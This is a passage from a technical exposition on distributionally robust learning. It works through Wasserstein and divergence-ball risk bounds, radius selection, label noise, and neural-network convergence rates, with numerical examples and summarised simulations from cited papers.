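Under Q, g has a risk of about 0.0099 and a shifted copy of g has zero risk, so the ordinary excess of g is also about 0.0099. The worst-case risk of g around P is at most 11δ = 0.011. Every other function has a worst-case risk of at least 0.0095, because the adversary can shift the inputs up or down, and the two shifts produce responses that differ by about 0.02 at almost every input. The excess worst-case risk of g is therefore at most 0.0015. Adding 4δ gives 0.0055, which is well below the ordinary excess.

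The safe constant 2(d + 1) is 202 here, but a smaller one works when α = 2. Along any line, the square of a function's slope is at most twice the product of its largest value and its largest curvature. In H², these are at most 1 and d, so Λ_g ≤ √(2d) and the constant 2(1 + √(2d)), about 30 here, is enough.

Robust training can improve on ordinary training at this step. Ordinary training limits R_P(f) but not the steepness of f, so moving from P to Q can add δΛ₀(K + 1) to the risk of f and δΛ₀(Λ_g + 1) to the comparison. With K = 10, Λ_g = 1, Λ₀ = 1 and δ = 0.05, these additions total 0.65, compared with 0.2 after robust training. The advantage appears only if the bound on the excess worst-case risk has no δK term, as on bounded data. With the published δK term, the total for robust training is 1.65 + 0.2 = 1.85.

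For a divergence ball of order 2, steepness plays no part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from P to any distribution in the ball changes the risk of g by at most √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of its loss under P. Repeating the three steps gives

ordinary excess of f over g under Q ≤ excess worst-case risk of f + 2√(2ρ) · standard deviation of the loss of g,

provided that the comparison class for the worst-case risk contains g. With ρ = 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the added term is 0.06. If the best function makes no errors under P, it is zero.

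### When the new distribution may lie outside the ball

All of this assumes that the ball contains Q. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and bounds the excess risk under one particular Q at any W_1 distance w from P. It assumes that the data and losses are bounded and that every loss in the class is Λ-Lipschitz in the data point. It compares three methods.

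Robust satisficing, the least familiar of the three, has no radius. The learner accepts a loss on the sample of up to ε above the minimum, which sets a threshold τ. It then looks for the function with the smallest number κ such that, for every distribution Q′,

R_Q′(f) ≤ τ + κ·W_1(Q′, P_n).

In the dual form, the learner seeks the smallest multiplier at which the penalised risk on the sample is at most τ. Li and colleagues call κ the fragility, and it never exceeds Λ.

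With high probability, the excess under Q is at most the sum of a shift term, a penalty, a gap between environments, and a sampling term of order 1/√n. Let f_P be the function in the class with the smallest ordinary risk under P.

| Method | Shift term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | Λw | 0 |
| Robust optimisation with radius δ | Λ · distance from Q to the ball | R_P(f_P; δ) − R_P(f_P) |
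| Robust satisficing with tolerance ε | κw | ε |

The gap between environments is the smallest risk under P minus the smallest risk under Q. It is the same for all three methods and is negative if Q is harder to predict than P. The sampling terms avoid the n^(−1/d) rate of an earlier bound for robust satisficing because the proof bounds differences in expected loss instead of the Wasserstein distance between P and P_n.

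For robust optimisation, the distance from Q to the ball is w − δ when δ ≤ w, because a mixture of P and Q with weight δ/w on Q lies on the edge of the ball at that distance from Q. Each unit of radius therefore removes Λ from the bound and adds at most the steepness of the loss of f_P. Suppose that Λ = 11 and w = 0.05, and that f_P is fairly flat, so the penalty is 2δ.

| Radius | Shift term | Penalty | Sum |
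|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best radius is the size of the shift. If f_P is the steepest function in the class, the penalty can cancel the whole gain, and every radius up to w gives the same bound as empirical risk minimisation.

The result is also consistent with the constant 4. At δ = w, the penalty is at most δΛ₀(1 + s_P) and the gap between environments is at most δΛ₀(1 + s_Q), where s_P and s_Q are the slopes of the best functions under P and Q. If both slopes are at most 1, the penalty and the gap sum to at most 4δΛ₀.

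Li and colleagues illustrate the methods with the loss |1 − xz|, where the learner chooses x between 0 and 1, and z always equals 1 under P. Empirical risk minimisation and robust optimisation with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1. Robust satisficing chooses x = 1 − ε, with κ = 1 − ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and z shifts by 0.2.

| Value of z under Q | Excess of x = 1 | Excess of x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
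| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 |

Robust satisficing helps if z rises and hurts if z falls. In both cases, its shift term and penalty total 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, compared with 0.2 for the other two methods (when δ ≤ 0.2). When z rises, robust satisficing has the larger bound but the smaller excess, so the bounds alone are not enough to rank the methods.

### Experiments with shifted data

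Li and colleagues recommend choosing δ or ε based on what the user knows about the shift. If the user knows its size but not its direction, robust optimisation has the advantage, because the radius can match the size. If the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can do better, because its guarantee isn't limited to shifts within a fixed radius. Simulations of a two-product newsvendor problem supported both conclusions.

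Another experiment simulated a network of warehouses facing higher demand than in the training data. The robust methods ordered more stock in advance and so relied less on emergency orders and transfers between sites. When advance orders were cheap and the user greatly underestimated the rise in demand, robust satisficing had the lower total cost. Its advantage narrowed as advance orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the user overestimated the rise. The experiments used Gaussian data, which are unbounded and so violate the theorems' assumptions.

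Liu and colleagues tested Wasserstein training on simulated data with ten inputs and 1,000 training cases. They drew a share of the training cases from a shifted distribution and doubled that share in the test set. They capped the network's Lipschitz constant at 10 and chose the radius by cross-validation. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Task | Shifted share in training | Ordinary training | Robust training |
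|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with squared loss, test error | 0 | 1.099 | 0.982 |
| Regression with squared loss, test error | 10% | 1.446 | 1.284 |
| Classification, test accuracy | 0 | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Classification, test accuracy | 25% | 49.2% | 50.7% |

In regression, the error fell by about 10 per cent with or without a shift. In classification, the gain was largest without a shift. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from regularisation, which would help on a small sample even without a shift. In the last row, half the test cases have reversed labels, so no classifier could be expected to do much better than 50 per cent. On a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits with corrupted images and some wrong labels, the gains were mostly below one percentage point.

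### Label noise

Wrong labels give a simple case in which one can calculate the necessary radius. Code the two classes as −1 and 1, so that changing a label moves a data point by 2. If a share ξ of the labels is wrong, correcting them moves that share by 2 and leaves the rest in place, so the clean and noisy distributions lie within

W_p ≤ 2ξ^(1/p)

of each other. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, a radius of 0.02 is enough at order 1, but order 2 requires 0.2 by this formula and order infinity requires 2.

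Liu and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier trained on noisy labels has a small excess error under the clean distribution if the radius is at least 2ξ^(1/p) and δK is small. The second condition is hard to meet. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − f(X)Y) with predictions between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz constant in the data point is at most K + 1. At K = 10, the term 3δ(K + 1) is 0.66 at order 1 and 6.6 at order 2.

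A direct argument gives a much smaller bound. The hinge loss lies between 0 and 2 here, so changing 1 per cent of the labels changes the risk of any function by at most 0.02. The excess risk under the clean distribution is therefore at most the excess risk under the noisy one plus 0.04, for any training method and any K. The Wasserstein bound is larger because the ball also includes distributions produced by other changes, such as a shift of every input by 0.02.

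A divergence ball can also handle this kind of noise, but only when the training labels are noisy and the later labels are clean. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ξ = 0.01, independently of the input, and the clean label is a fixed function of the input. The clean distribution is then a reweighting of the noisy one that gives the wrong cases zero weight, and its order-2 divergence from the noisy distribution is ξ/(2(1 − ξ)), or about 0.005. The ball doesn't protect a learner who trains on clean data and expects noisy labels later, because the wrong cases have probability zero under P.

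With noisy training data and 0–1 loss, we can compute the term 2√(2ρ) times the standard deviation exactly. The classifier that always predicts the clean label errs on 1 per cent of the noisy cases, so its loss has standard deviation √(0.01 × 0.99). Multiplying this by 2√(2ρ) = 2√(0.01/0.99) gives 0.02, the same value as the direct argument.

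## Choosing a radius that makes the training objective an upper bound

Some guarantees for robust training do not refer to the best achievable risk at all. They state that, with probability at least 1 − η,

R_P(f) ≤ R_n(f; δ) for every f in F.

The right side of the inequality is the training objective. If training ends with an objective of 0.30, the expected loss on new data from P is at most 0.30. The inequality holds for every function in the class, so training need not find the exact minimiser. But if an imperfect search for the worst distribution understates the objective by up to 0.02, the bound becomes 0.32.

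This inequality limits the error in one direction only, unlike a bound on the two-sided gap G_n, and it does not compare f with any other function, so it is not an excess-risk bound. If F contains a single function, the excess is always zero, but at δ = 0 the inequality still fails on the roughly half of all samples whose average loss falls below the expected loss. The radius has to be large enough to cover that shortfall.

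### Putting P inside the ball

The inequality holds for every function and every loss when the ball around P_n contains P (W_p(P_n, P) ≤ δ). Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn based the first guarantee of this kind on that fact in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) sets the radius this way for controllers, and *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extends the argument to a radius that a trained model predicts from the data. The predicted radius only has to exceed the true distance with probability 1 − η.

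Let m be the number of coordinates of a data point, so m = d + 1 for d inputs and a response. For light-tailed distributions with m above 2, a theorem of Fournier and Guillin gives an order-1 Wasserstein radius that scales as n^(−1/m). With m = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 0.25, ignoring constants, while n^(−1/2) is 0.001. Halving the radius of 0.25 takes 1,024 times as much data.

A better proof would not allow a much smaller radius. Suppose P is uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube and distance is the largest coordinate difference. The points within 0.1 of a given sample point form a cube of volume 0.2¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷, so a million such cubes cover at most about 10 per cent of the unit cube. At least 89 per cent of the mass of P therefore lies more than 0.1 from every sample point, and W_1(P_n, P) is at least 0.089. A ball of radius 0.001 around P_n therefore does not contain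 P for any sample of a million points.

The class F determines whether the inequality needs so large a radius. W_1(P_n, P) is also the most by which the expectation of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can exceed its sample average. If the losses of F include all such functions, then R_P(f) exceeds R_n(f) by W_1(P_n, P) for some f. The adversary can add at most δ to the loss of this f, so the inequality fails whenever δ is smaller than W_1(P_n, P), and a guarantee with a smaller radius requires a restricted class.

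The alternative is to assume more about P, as *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2022) does by centring the ball at a fitted parametric distribution instead of P_n. If the data are normal with a known covariance, only the mean has to be estimated. With ten coordinates of variance 1 and a million observations, the fitted distribution typically lies about √(10/1,000,000) ≈ 0.003 from P. If the data are not normal, the radius must also cover the distance from P to the normal family, which more data does not reduce.

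### Linear scores, and a loss that is flat at the data

For some classes, the inequality can hold even if the ball does not contain P. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study losses that depend on the data only through a linear score w·z. As Q ranges over a ball of radius δ, the distribution of the score ranges over exactly the one-dimensional ball of radius δ‖w‖ around the sample scores. The inequality for w therefore holds if this one-dimensional ball contains the true distribution of the score. At order 1, a radius of order n^(−1/2) suffices if ‖w‖ is bounded away from zero. Using a cover of the weights extends the result to all w, but introduces a logarithm, a factor that grows with the number of weights, and a remainder of order 1/n.

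Wu and colleagues state the same radius for every order p, but it is too small at order 2. In the earlier example, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the function always predicts 0. The radius fails there if the loss is replaced by a bounded smooth one, equal to 3u² − 2|u|³ for errors u up to 1 in size and to 1 beyond. This loss is flat at both data values, so moving a point by t raises it by at most 3t², and an order-2 adversary with radius δ can raise the average loss by at most 3δ². For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that increase is at most 0.0003, while the share of ones in the sample has a standard deviation of 0.005. The inequality therefore fails on about 47 per cent of samples. It needs a radius of about 0.05 to hold on 95 per cent of them.

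In general, for a loss like this, 3δ² must be of order n^(−1/2), so δ must be of order n^(−1/4). The guarantees below either exclude such cases or use the larger radius.

### Gao's argument from the variation of the loss

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtains a radius of order n^(−1/2) without linear scores. The main assumption is a transportation-information inequality,

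W_p(Q, P) ≤ √(C · KL(Q‖P)) for every Q,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At order 1 it holds for some C exactly when P has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For normal data whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, C = 2 works at orders 1 and 2, whatever the number of coordinates.

The idea is easiest to follow at order 1, for one function whose loss has Lipschitz constant Λ:

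1. For the average loss to fall ε below R_P(f), the sample has to look like a sample from some Q with a risk lower by ε. The probability of this is roughly exp(−n·KL(Q‖P)).
2. Lowering the risk by ε requires moving the mass by at least ε/Λ on average, so W_1(Q, P) ≥ ε/Λ.
3. By the assumption, KL(Q‖P) is then at least ε²/(CΛ²), so the probability is at most exp(−nε²/(CΛ²)).

Setting this probability to η gives ε = Λ√(C log(1/η)/n), so the amount by which the loss can fall below its expectation is proportional to Λ. On unbounded data, if the loss attains its steepest slope far from the data, the order-1 adversary adds exactly δΛ. The radius δ = √(C log(1/η)/n) is therefore enough for every Λ. With C = 2, η = 0.05 and a million observations, this radius is 0.0024.

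To bound a whole class of losses, Gao first uses a cover of the parameters at scale 1/n. This adds the logarithm of the covering number to log(1/η), and a remainder of order 1/n to the bound. For a portfolio with loss w·z, where z holds the asset returns and w has length at most 1, the radius with C = 2 and a million observations is about 0.018 for ten assets and 0.17 for a thousand. The radius now depends on the number of parameters instead of the dimension of the data, but only through a square root.

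Local Rademacher complexity can remove this dependence. It measures the complexity of only those functions whose squared Lipschitz constant is at most r, including scaled-down copies of steeper ones. For the portfolio, if the returns have a root mean square length of at most 1, this complexity is at most √(r/n) for any number of assets. Gao looks for the level r at which the bound on the complexity equals r, here 1/n, and uses the radius

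2√(Ct/n) + √(4r + 2/n),

with a remainder of 4r + 2/n. The guarantee fails with probability at most e^(−t) times a factor that grows like log n. For 95 per cent confidence and a million observations, the radius is about 0.009, with ten assets or a thousand.

At order 2, the root mean square gradient replaces the Lipschitz constant, and the losses must have Lipschitz gradients. The order-2 version of the assumption on P excludes the two-valued example above. Shifting a small share q of the mass from 0 to 1 gives a distance of √q but a divergence of only about 2q², so no constant C satisfies the assumption.

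### Turning sampling error into lost radius

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the remainder at order 2 by working with the dual losses φ_γ. Suppose the best multiplier is at least some γ₀ > 0 for every function in the class. Let b be the largest value of

(E_P[φ_γ(Z; f)] − (1/n) Σ φ_γ(Z_i; f)) / γ

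over all f and all γ ≥ γ₀. The sample average of φ_γ is then at least its expectation minus γb, and the dual formula gives

R_n(f; δ) ≥ inf over γ of {γ(δ² − b) + E_P[φ_γ(Z; f)]} = R_P(f; √(δ² − b)).

Sampling error reduces the squared radius by b instead of adding a term to the bound. If b is at most δ², the right side is at least R_P(f).

The size of b is of order 1/(γ₀√n), so the proof needs a large γ₀. In the earlier example with absolute loss and f(x) = 3x, the best multiplier is 2/δ, which was 40 at δ = 0.05. When γ₀ grows like 1/δ, b is at most cδ/√n for some constant c, and a radius of c/√n is enough. In the two-valued example, the best multiplier stays near 3 however small the radius, so b is of order 1/√n and δ again has to be of order n^(−1/4). Azizian and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the mean squared gradient of the loss to have a positive lower bound over the class.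 This also excludes squared loss with a function that predicts perfectly, since the gradient is then zero at every data point.

Their other assumptions are that the data space is convex, closed and bounded, that the support of the distribution P lies some distance from the boundary of that space, and that the losses are twice differentiable with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives. The condition on the losses allows networks with hyperbolic tangent units but excludes those whose activation functions have kinks.

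The radius also has an upper limit of about half the critical radius. At the critical radius, the adversary can move all the data to the points where some function in the class has its highest loss, so that function's worst-case risk no longer depends on P. In the two-valued example, this involves moving half the mass by one unit, which requires an order-2 radius of √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

### Extending the result to nonsmooth models

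Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, keep the dual argument but don't require smooth losses. They assume a closed and bounded data space, continuous losses that form a compact class with a finite entropy integral J, and a positive critical radius. Nonsmooth networks qualify if their weights are bounded. They use the convexity of the dual in γ to show that the optimal multiplier also stays above some γ₀ on the sample, even where the losses are not differentiable.

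The radius here is a transport cost, not a distance, and must be at least a/√n for a constant a. At order 1, cost and distance are the same. At order 2, the cost is the squared distance, so the radius in distance is of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.032 for a million observations. The two-valued example shows that this rate is unavoidable without a condition on the gradient.

The constant a is explicit but large. If no loss exceeds 1 in size and J, γ₀ and the critical radius all equal 1, the theorem applies at 95 per cent confidence only from about 2.6 million observations. At that sample size, the order-1 radius must exceed 0.18, while n^(−1/10) is 0.23 for data with ten coordinates, so the faster rate reduces the radius only a little. J also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data if the class contains all Lipschitz functions, which is consistent with the lower limit on the radius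 derived earlier.

| Result | Order | Radius, constants aside | Data | Loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball contains P | 1 | n^(−1/m) for m > 2 | light tails | any | none |
| Gao | 1 | n^(−1/2) | unbounded, normal-type tails | Lipschitz, steepest far from the data | 1/n |
| Gao | 2 | n^(−1/2) | stronger transport inequality | Lipschitz gradient | 1/n |
| Azizian and colleagues | 2 | n^(−1/2) | bounded, convex | smooth, gradient not zero on average | none |
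| Le and Malick | p | n^(−1/(2p)) | bounded | continuous | none |

The remainders of order 1/n assume that the complexity of the class stays fixed.

Li and colleagues observe that most existing generalisation bounds require a radius that vanishes as n grows. This does not really restrict the upper bound on R_P(f), because R_n(f; δ) never falls as δ rises, so if the inequality holds at one radius, it holds at every larger one with the same remainder. A fixed radius matters more when the test distribution differs from P. The two dual arguments explicitly allow a fixed radius, and because they bound the worst-case risk around P, the part of the radius not needed for sampling error also covers shifted test distributions.

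In a simulation with 500 logistic regression problems, each with 100 observations and five inputs, Le and Malick found that the inequality often failed at small radii and always held at large ones. The smallest radius at which it holds reliably does not necessarily predict best. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) therefore records three radii: the one that cross-validation selects, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest one at which the inequality holds in 95 per cent of trials.

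### From an upper bound to an excess-risk bound

To show that f̂ is nearly as good as the best function in F, one also has to bound the training objective at that best function. Let g be the function in F with the smallest ordinary risk, and let Λ* be the Lipschitz constant of its loss in the data point. If the ball contains P, then

R_P(f̂) ≤ R_n(f̂; δ) ≤ R_n(g; δ) ≤ R_P(g) + 2δΛ*.

The middle step holds because f̂ minimises the objective. The last holds because every distribution in the ball lies within δ of P_n, and so within 2δ of P. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the resulting bound on the ordinary excess, 2δΛ*, depends on no function in the class except g, so the class could have infinitely many parameters.

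This bound helps only if the data have few coordinates and the loss of g is fairly flat. With two inputs, a response and a million observations, the radius is about 0.01, and Λ* = 2 gives an excess of at most 0.04, constants aside. With 20 inputs, the radius is 0.52 and the bound is 2.1. At the same sample size, uniform convergence gave an average deviation of at most 0.31 for the earlier network with 20 inputs and 860 parameters, and so an average excess of at most 0.62. The bound still depends partly on the class, because enlarging the class can replace g with a better but steeper function.

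The dimension matters less with the maximum mean discrepancy as the measure of distance. This is the largest difference in expectation over functions whose norm, defined by a chosen kernel, is at most 1. For a kernel with values up to 1, Zeng and Lam show that a radius of (1 + √(2 log(1/η)))/√n is enough in any dimension. With a million observations and η = 0.05, the radius is 0.0034 and the excess is at most 0.0069 times the kernel norm of the loss of g. That norm has to be finite, but with a Gaussian kernel it is infinite for every nonzero polynomial, including the squared loss of a linear g. For smooth losses outside the kernel's function space, the proven rate slows from 1/√n to a negative power of log n.

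For chi-square balls around P_n, Zeng and Lam assume that P has finitely many possible values, since otherwise the ball may never contain P. The excess then falls like n^(−1/2), but the theorem applies only when n is very large. With ten equally likely values and η = 0.05, it requires 40 trillion observations.

Zeng and Lam's experiment shows the most favourable case. The learner chooses a vector θ, and the loss is ½‖θ − v‖² + z·(θ − v), where v is known and z is noise with mean zero. At θ = v the loss is zero for every z, so no adversary can raise it. With five dimensions, noise between −100 and 100, and 200 observations, robust training with a kernel ball had an average excess below 10⁻²⁰, compared with about 10 for ordinary training. They used the best radius from a grid.

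The same chain of inequalities works for the smaller radii. It bounds the excess by δΛ*, plus the sampling error at g and any remainder, but δ now depends on the complexity of the class. In Iyengar and colleagues' comparison of the two choices of radius, the bound depends on the complexity of the class if the radius is small, and on the dimension of the data if the ball has to contain P.

### A true bound on a poor function

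f̂ can have a small excess over F and still predict poorly, because g may be poor too. Suppose X is uniform between −1 and 1, Y = X, the loss is absolute error, and the learner considers only constant functions. The best constant is 0, with an ordinary risk of 0.5.

With 10,000 observations, the average loss of any constant between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.006. An order-1 radius of 0.02 adds 0.02 to each average, so the inequality holds with high probability. The training objective is then about 0.52, slightly above the learned constant's true risk of about 0.5, and the learned constant is close to the best one.

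The function f(x) = x has zero ordinary risk and a worst-case risk of at most 0.04 at the same radius. If the comparison class contains this function, the learned constant therefore has an excess worst-case risk of at least 0.48. This excess is approximation error, which more data would not remove.

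## Choosing network size and radius, with numbers

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues adds up the estimation error, the approximation error and the cost of the ambiguity set, in that order. For a loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction error and a Wasserstein ball of any order, the average excess worst-case risk is at most a constant times

√(W²L log(KL)) · log n / √n + K^(−α/(d+1)) + δK.

W is the width of the network, L its number of hidden layers and K the cap on its weight norms.

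### Balancing the terms

Leave out constants and logarithms for now, and keep the depth fixed.

1. Extra width only adds to the estimation error, so take the smallest width that the approximation theorem allows, W = K^((2d+α)/(2d+2)). The estimation error is then K^((2d+α)/(2d+2))/√n.
2. As K grows, this error rises and the approximation error falls. Setting them equal gives K^((2d+3α)/(2d+2)) = √n, so K = n^((d+1)/(2d+3α)).
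3. With this K, the width is n^((2d+α)/(4d+6α)), and both errors are n^(−α/(2d+3α)).
4. The ambiguity term δK is no larger than the other two as long as δ is at most n^(−(d+1+α)/(2d+3α)).

For α = 2, the largest radius in step 4 is n^(−1/2) for every d. The smaller radii in the previous section, at which the training objective bounds the ordinary risk, have the same order. For α below 2, the radius that keeps the rate is too small for those guarantees.

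For d = 4, α = 2 and n = 1,000,000, K and the width are both n^(5/14), or about 139, and the largest radius is 0.001. Each of the three terms is n^(−1/7), or about 0.14. With the eight hidden layers that the theorem requires, the network has about 137,000 weights and biases.

The table shows other values of K at the same n and radius.

| K and width | Estimation | Approximation | Ambiguity | Sum |
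|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.398 | 0.010 | 0.418 |
| 44 | 0.044 | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.308 |
| 139 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.417 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.500 | 1.083 |

The sum is smallest at K = 44, where the terms are not equal. Balancing them gives the right power of n but not the best constant in front of it.

Halving the main term from 0.14 to 0.07 takes 2⁷ = 128 times the data. K then rises to about 790, and the radius has to fall to about 0.00009. With 20 inputs instead of four, the main term at a million observations is 0.55, and halving it takes about 8 million times the data.

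### Restoring the logarithms

With logarithms included, the estimation term in the theorem is of order (log n)^(3/2) · n^(−α/(2d+3α)). At a million observations, the logarithmic factor is about 51, which raises the term from 0.14 to 7.1. If the loss is the absolute error and predictions and responses lie between −1 and 1, the excess risk cannot exceed 2, so the bound is useless. The term increases until n reaches about 36,000, because the logarithmic factor initially grows faster than n^(−1/7) falls. It drops below 2 only at about 40 trillion observations.

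If we include the factor of 51 when balancing the estimation and approximation errors, the network size K falls from 139 to about 8, and each error is 0.43. Their sum is then below 2, but still large for a loss with this range.

The logarithms come largely from the proof. Jiao, Wang and Yang's bound on the Rademacher complexity of these networks, given in an earlier section, is K√(2(L + 2 + log(d + 1))/n), which does not depend on the width. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, a standard contraction inequality gives the same bound for the networks' losses, even when responses are unbounded. The estimation part of the average excess is then at most twice the complexity, which is 1.34 at K = 139 and 0.13 at K = 14, with no further logarithm of n. This argument, which Liu and colleagues do not use, also improves the rate for α above 2, where the required width grows faster than K. For d =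 4 and α = 4, the rate improves from n^(−1/5) to n^(−2/9).

The larger problem is that all these figures set the constant in the approximation error to 1. The explicit approximation theorem requires K = 7 × 10¹⁵ for an error of 0.1. If the width W equals K, the ratio W/√n falls to 0.1 only at about 5 × 10³³ observations.

### When the radius is larger

If the radius δ is of order n^(−5/14), about 0.007 at a million observations, and K follows the formula, then δK equals 1 for every n and the bound stops shrinking. If the radius is fixed, the bound eventually grows with n. At δ = 0.001, for example, δK rises from 0.14 at a million observations to 1.6 at a billion.

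Liu and colleagues state that convergence is no longer guaranteed once the radius exceeds this order. That is true for their choice of K, but their general bound allows a smaller one. Balancing the approximation error against δK alone gives

K = δ^(−(d+1)/(d+1+α)),

and both terms equal δ^(α/(d+1+α)). At a radius of 0.007, K is then about 34. The two terms are 0.24 each, and the sum of all three is 0.52 instead of 1.28. If the learner uses the smaller of the two values of K, the bound tends to zero whenever the radius does, although slowly.

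If the radius is fixed, the bound cannot fall below a positive minimum, however much data there is. At δ = 0.05, with four inputs and α = 2, the approximation and ambiguity terms total at least 0.77 for every K.

When the data are bounded and the multiplier γ is fixed, the δK term disappears, so the excess penalised risk has the rate n^(−α/(2d+3α)) for every γ. In the example, the ordinary excess at order 2 has an extra 1/γ term, which matches the main term when γ is about 7. With this γ and absolute loss, an adversary facing a function with slope 1 moves each data point by about 0.14, far more than the radius of 0.001.

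### A threshold to choose as well

The Huber loss with threshold τ has Lipschitz constant τ, so a larger threshold raises every term in the bound, but a smaller one can bias the estimate if the noise is asymmetric. For noise with bounded variance and a small enough radius, Liu and colleagues bound the mean squared distance from the true regression function by the larger of τ·n^(−α/(2d+3α)) and τ^(−2), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

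In the example, with a million observations, the two are equal at τ = n^(1/21), or about 1.9, which gives a bound of 0.27. But the same proposition requires τ to be at least 4 log n, or about 55, which raises the bound to 7.7. The balanced threshold n^(1/21) does not meet this requirement until n reaches about 10⁵⁷, unless its hidden constant is large.

### Squared loss

Under squared loss with a ball of order at least 2, the approximation error is K^(−2α/(d+1)). Repeating the steps gives K = n^((d+1)/(2d+5α)), a rate of n^(−2α/(2d+5α)), and a largest radius of n^(−(d+1+2α)/(2d+5α)).

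With four inputs, α = 2 and a million observations, K and the width are about 46, and the main terms are 0.046. The largest radius is again 0.001. Halving the main terms requires about 23 times as many observations. The logarithmic factor is now (log n)^(5/2), about 710, which raises the estimation term to 33, although the squared loss cannot exceed 4 when predictions and responses are between −1 and 1.

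The same rate applies to the mean squared distance between the learned function and f₀. Without the logarithms, a value of 0.046 would mean a typical prediction error of about 0.22.

### Rates without an adversary

The classical rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)) is the best possible order for the excess ordinary risk under squared loss. In the example it is n^(−1/2), or 0.001. It isn't directly comparable with n^(−1/7), which concerns worst-case risk under Lipschitz losses. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) provides a closer comparison. Without an attack, the best possible order for the average absolute distance from f₀ is n^(−α/(2α+d)). When f₀ is also the median response at each input, this distance is an upper bound on the ordinary excess risk under absolute loss.

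| Loss or distance | Risk | Rate | At n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance, best estimator | ordinary | n^(−α/(2α+d)) | 0.032 | 16 times |
| Lipschitz loss, norm-constrained networks | worst-case | n^(−α/(2d+3α)) | 0.14 | 128 times |
| Squared, best estimator | ordinary | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | 0.001 | 4 times |
| Squared, norm-constrained networks | ordinary | n^(−α/(d+2α+1)) | 0.046 | 23 times |
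| Squared, norm-constrained networks | worst-case | n^(−2α/(2d+5α)) | 0.046 | 23 times |

The two worst-case rows assume the largest radius that keeps the rate, and all rows leave out constants and logarithms.

Liu and colleagues' rate of n^(−α/(2d+3α)) is for Lipschitz losses, whereas Jiao, Wang and Yang's n^(−α/(d+2α+1)) is for squared loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the added model uncertainty, but when both rates are for squared loss, they are identical at α = 2, and their worst-case rate is faster for α below 2. The permitted radius is so small that ambiguity doesn't change the order of the bound. The gap to the classical rate comes from the norm cap and the 1/√n estimation bound, as it does for ordinary risk.

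Peng and Yang also study an adversary who moves each input by at most r inside the unit cube. For α of at least 1, the attack adds a term of order r to the absolute distance, so it does not change the rate until r reaches n^(−α/(2α+d)). That threshold is 0.032 in the example, about 30 times the radius in Liu and colleagues' theorem. The larger radius does not directly apply to Liu and colleagues' setting, because Peng and Yang measure the distance between the prediction at the moved input and f₀ at the original one, and their adversary cannot change responses.

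Their estimator divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial around the centre of each, instead of using a network. The cell width is of order n^(−1/(2α+d)), about 0.18 here, and needs to increase only when r exceeds that width. They leave open whether adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss on the sample, can reach the same rate.

These choices all depend on the smoothness α, which the learner doesn't know. Someone who assumes α = 1 in the example when the true value is 2 would choose K = 534 and a width of 285. At a radius of 0.001, the estimation term would then be 0.28 and the ambiguity term 0.53, instead of 0.14 each. Peng and Yang avoid this problem with a version of their estimator that adapts to the data and loses at most a logarithmic factor.

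### Simulations

The simulations of Liu and colleagues, discussed earlier, used 1,000 training cases, test sets of 500 cases and 20 runs. Each case had five continuous and five binary inputs. Shifted cases had their continuous inputs moved by up to 0.3. In regression, the regression function for these cases also had three terms weakened or removed. In classification, their labels were reversed. The probability that a training case was shifted ranged from 0 to 0.25.

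The table shows how much robust training reduces test error relative to ordinary training. Each average is over the six shift probabilities, with the range in brackets.

| Loss | Unshifted test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 6.6% (4.8 to 9.7) | 10.4% (9.8 to 11.4) |
| Huber | 6.0% (2.0 to 8.9) | 9.9% (6.9 to 11.2) |
| Quantile (median) | 4.3% (1.4 to 7.5) | 8.8% (6.5 to 10.4) |

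Robust training had the lower average error in all 36 comparisons, but the smallest gains may be noise. For example, with quantile loss and a shift probability of 0.2, it reduced average error on unshifted data by 1.4 per cent, with a reported spread of 3.9.

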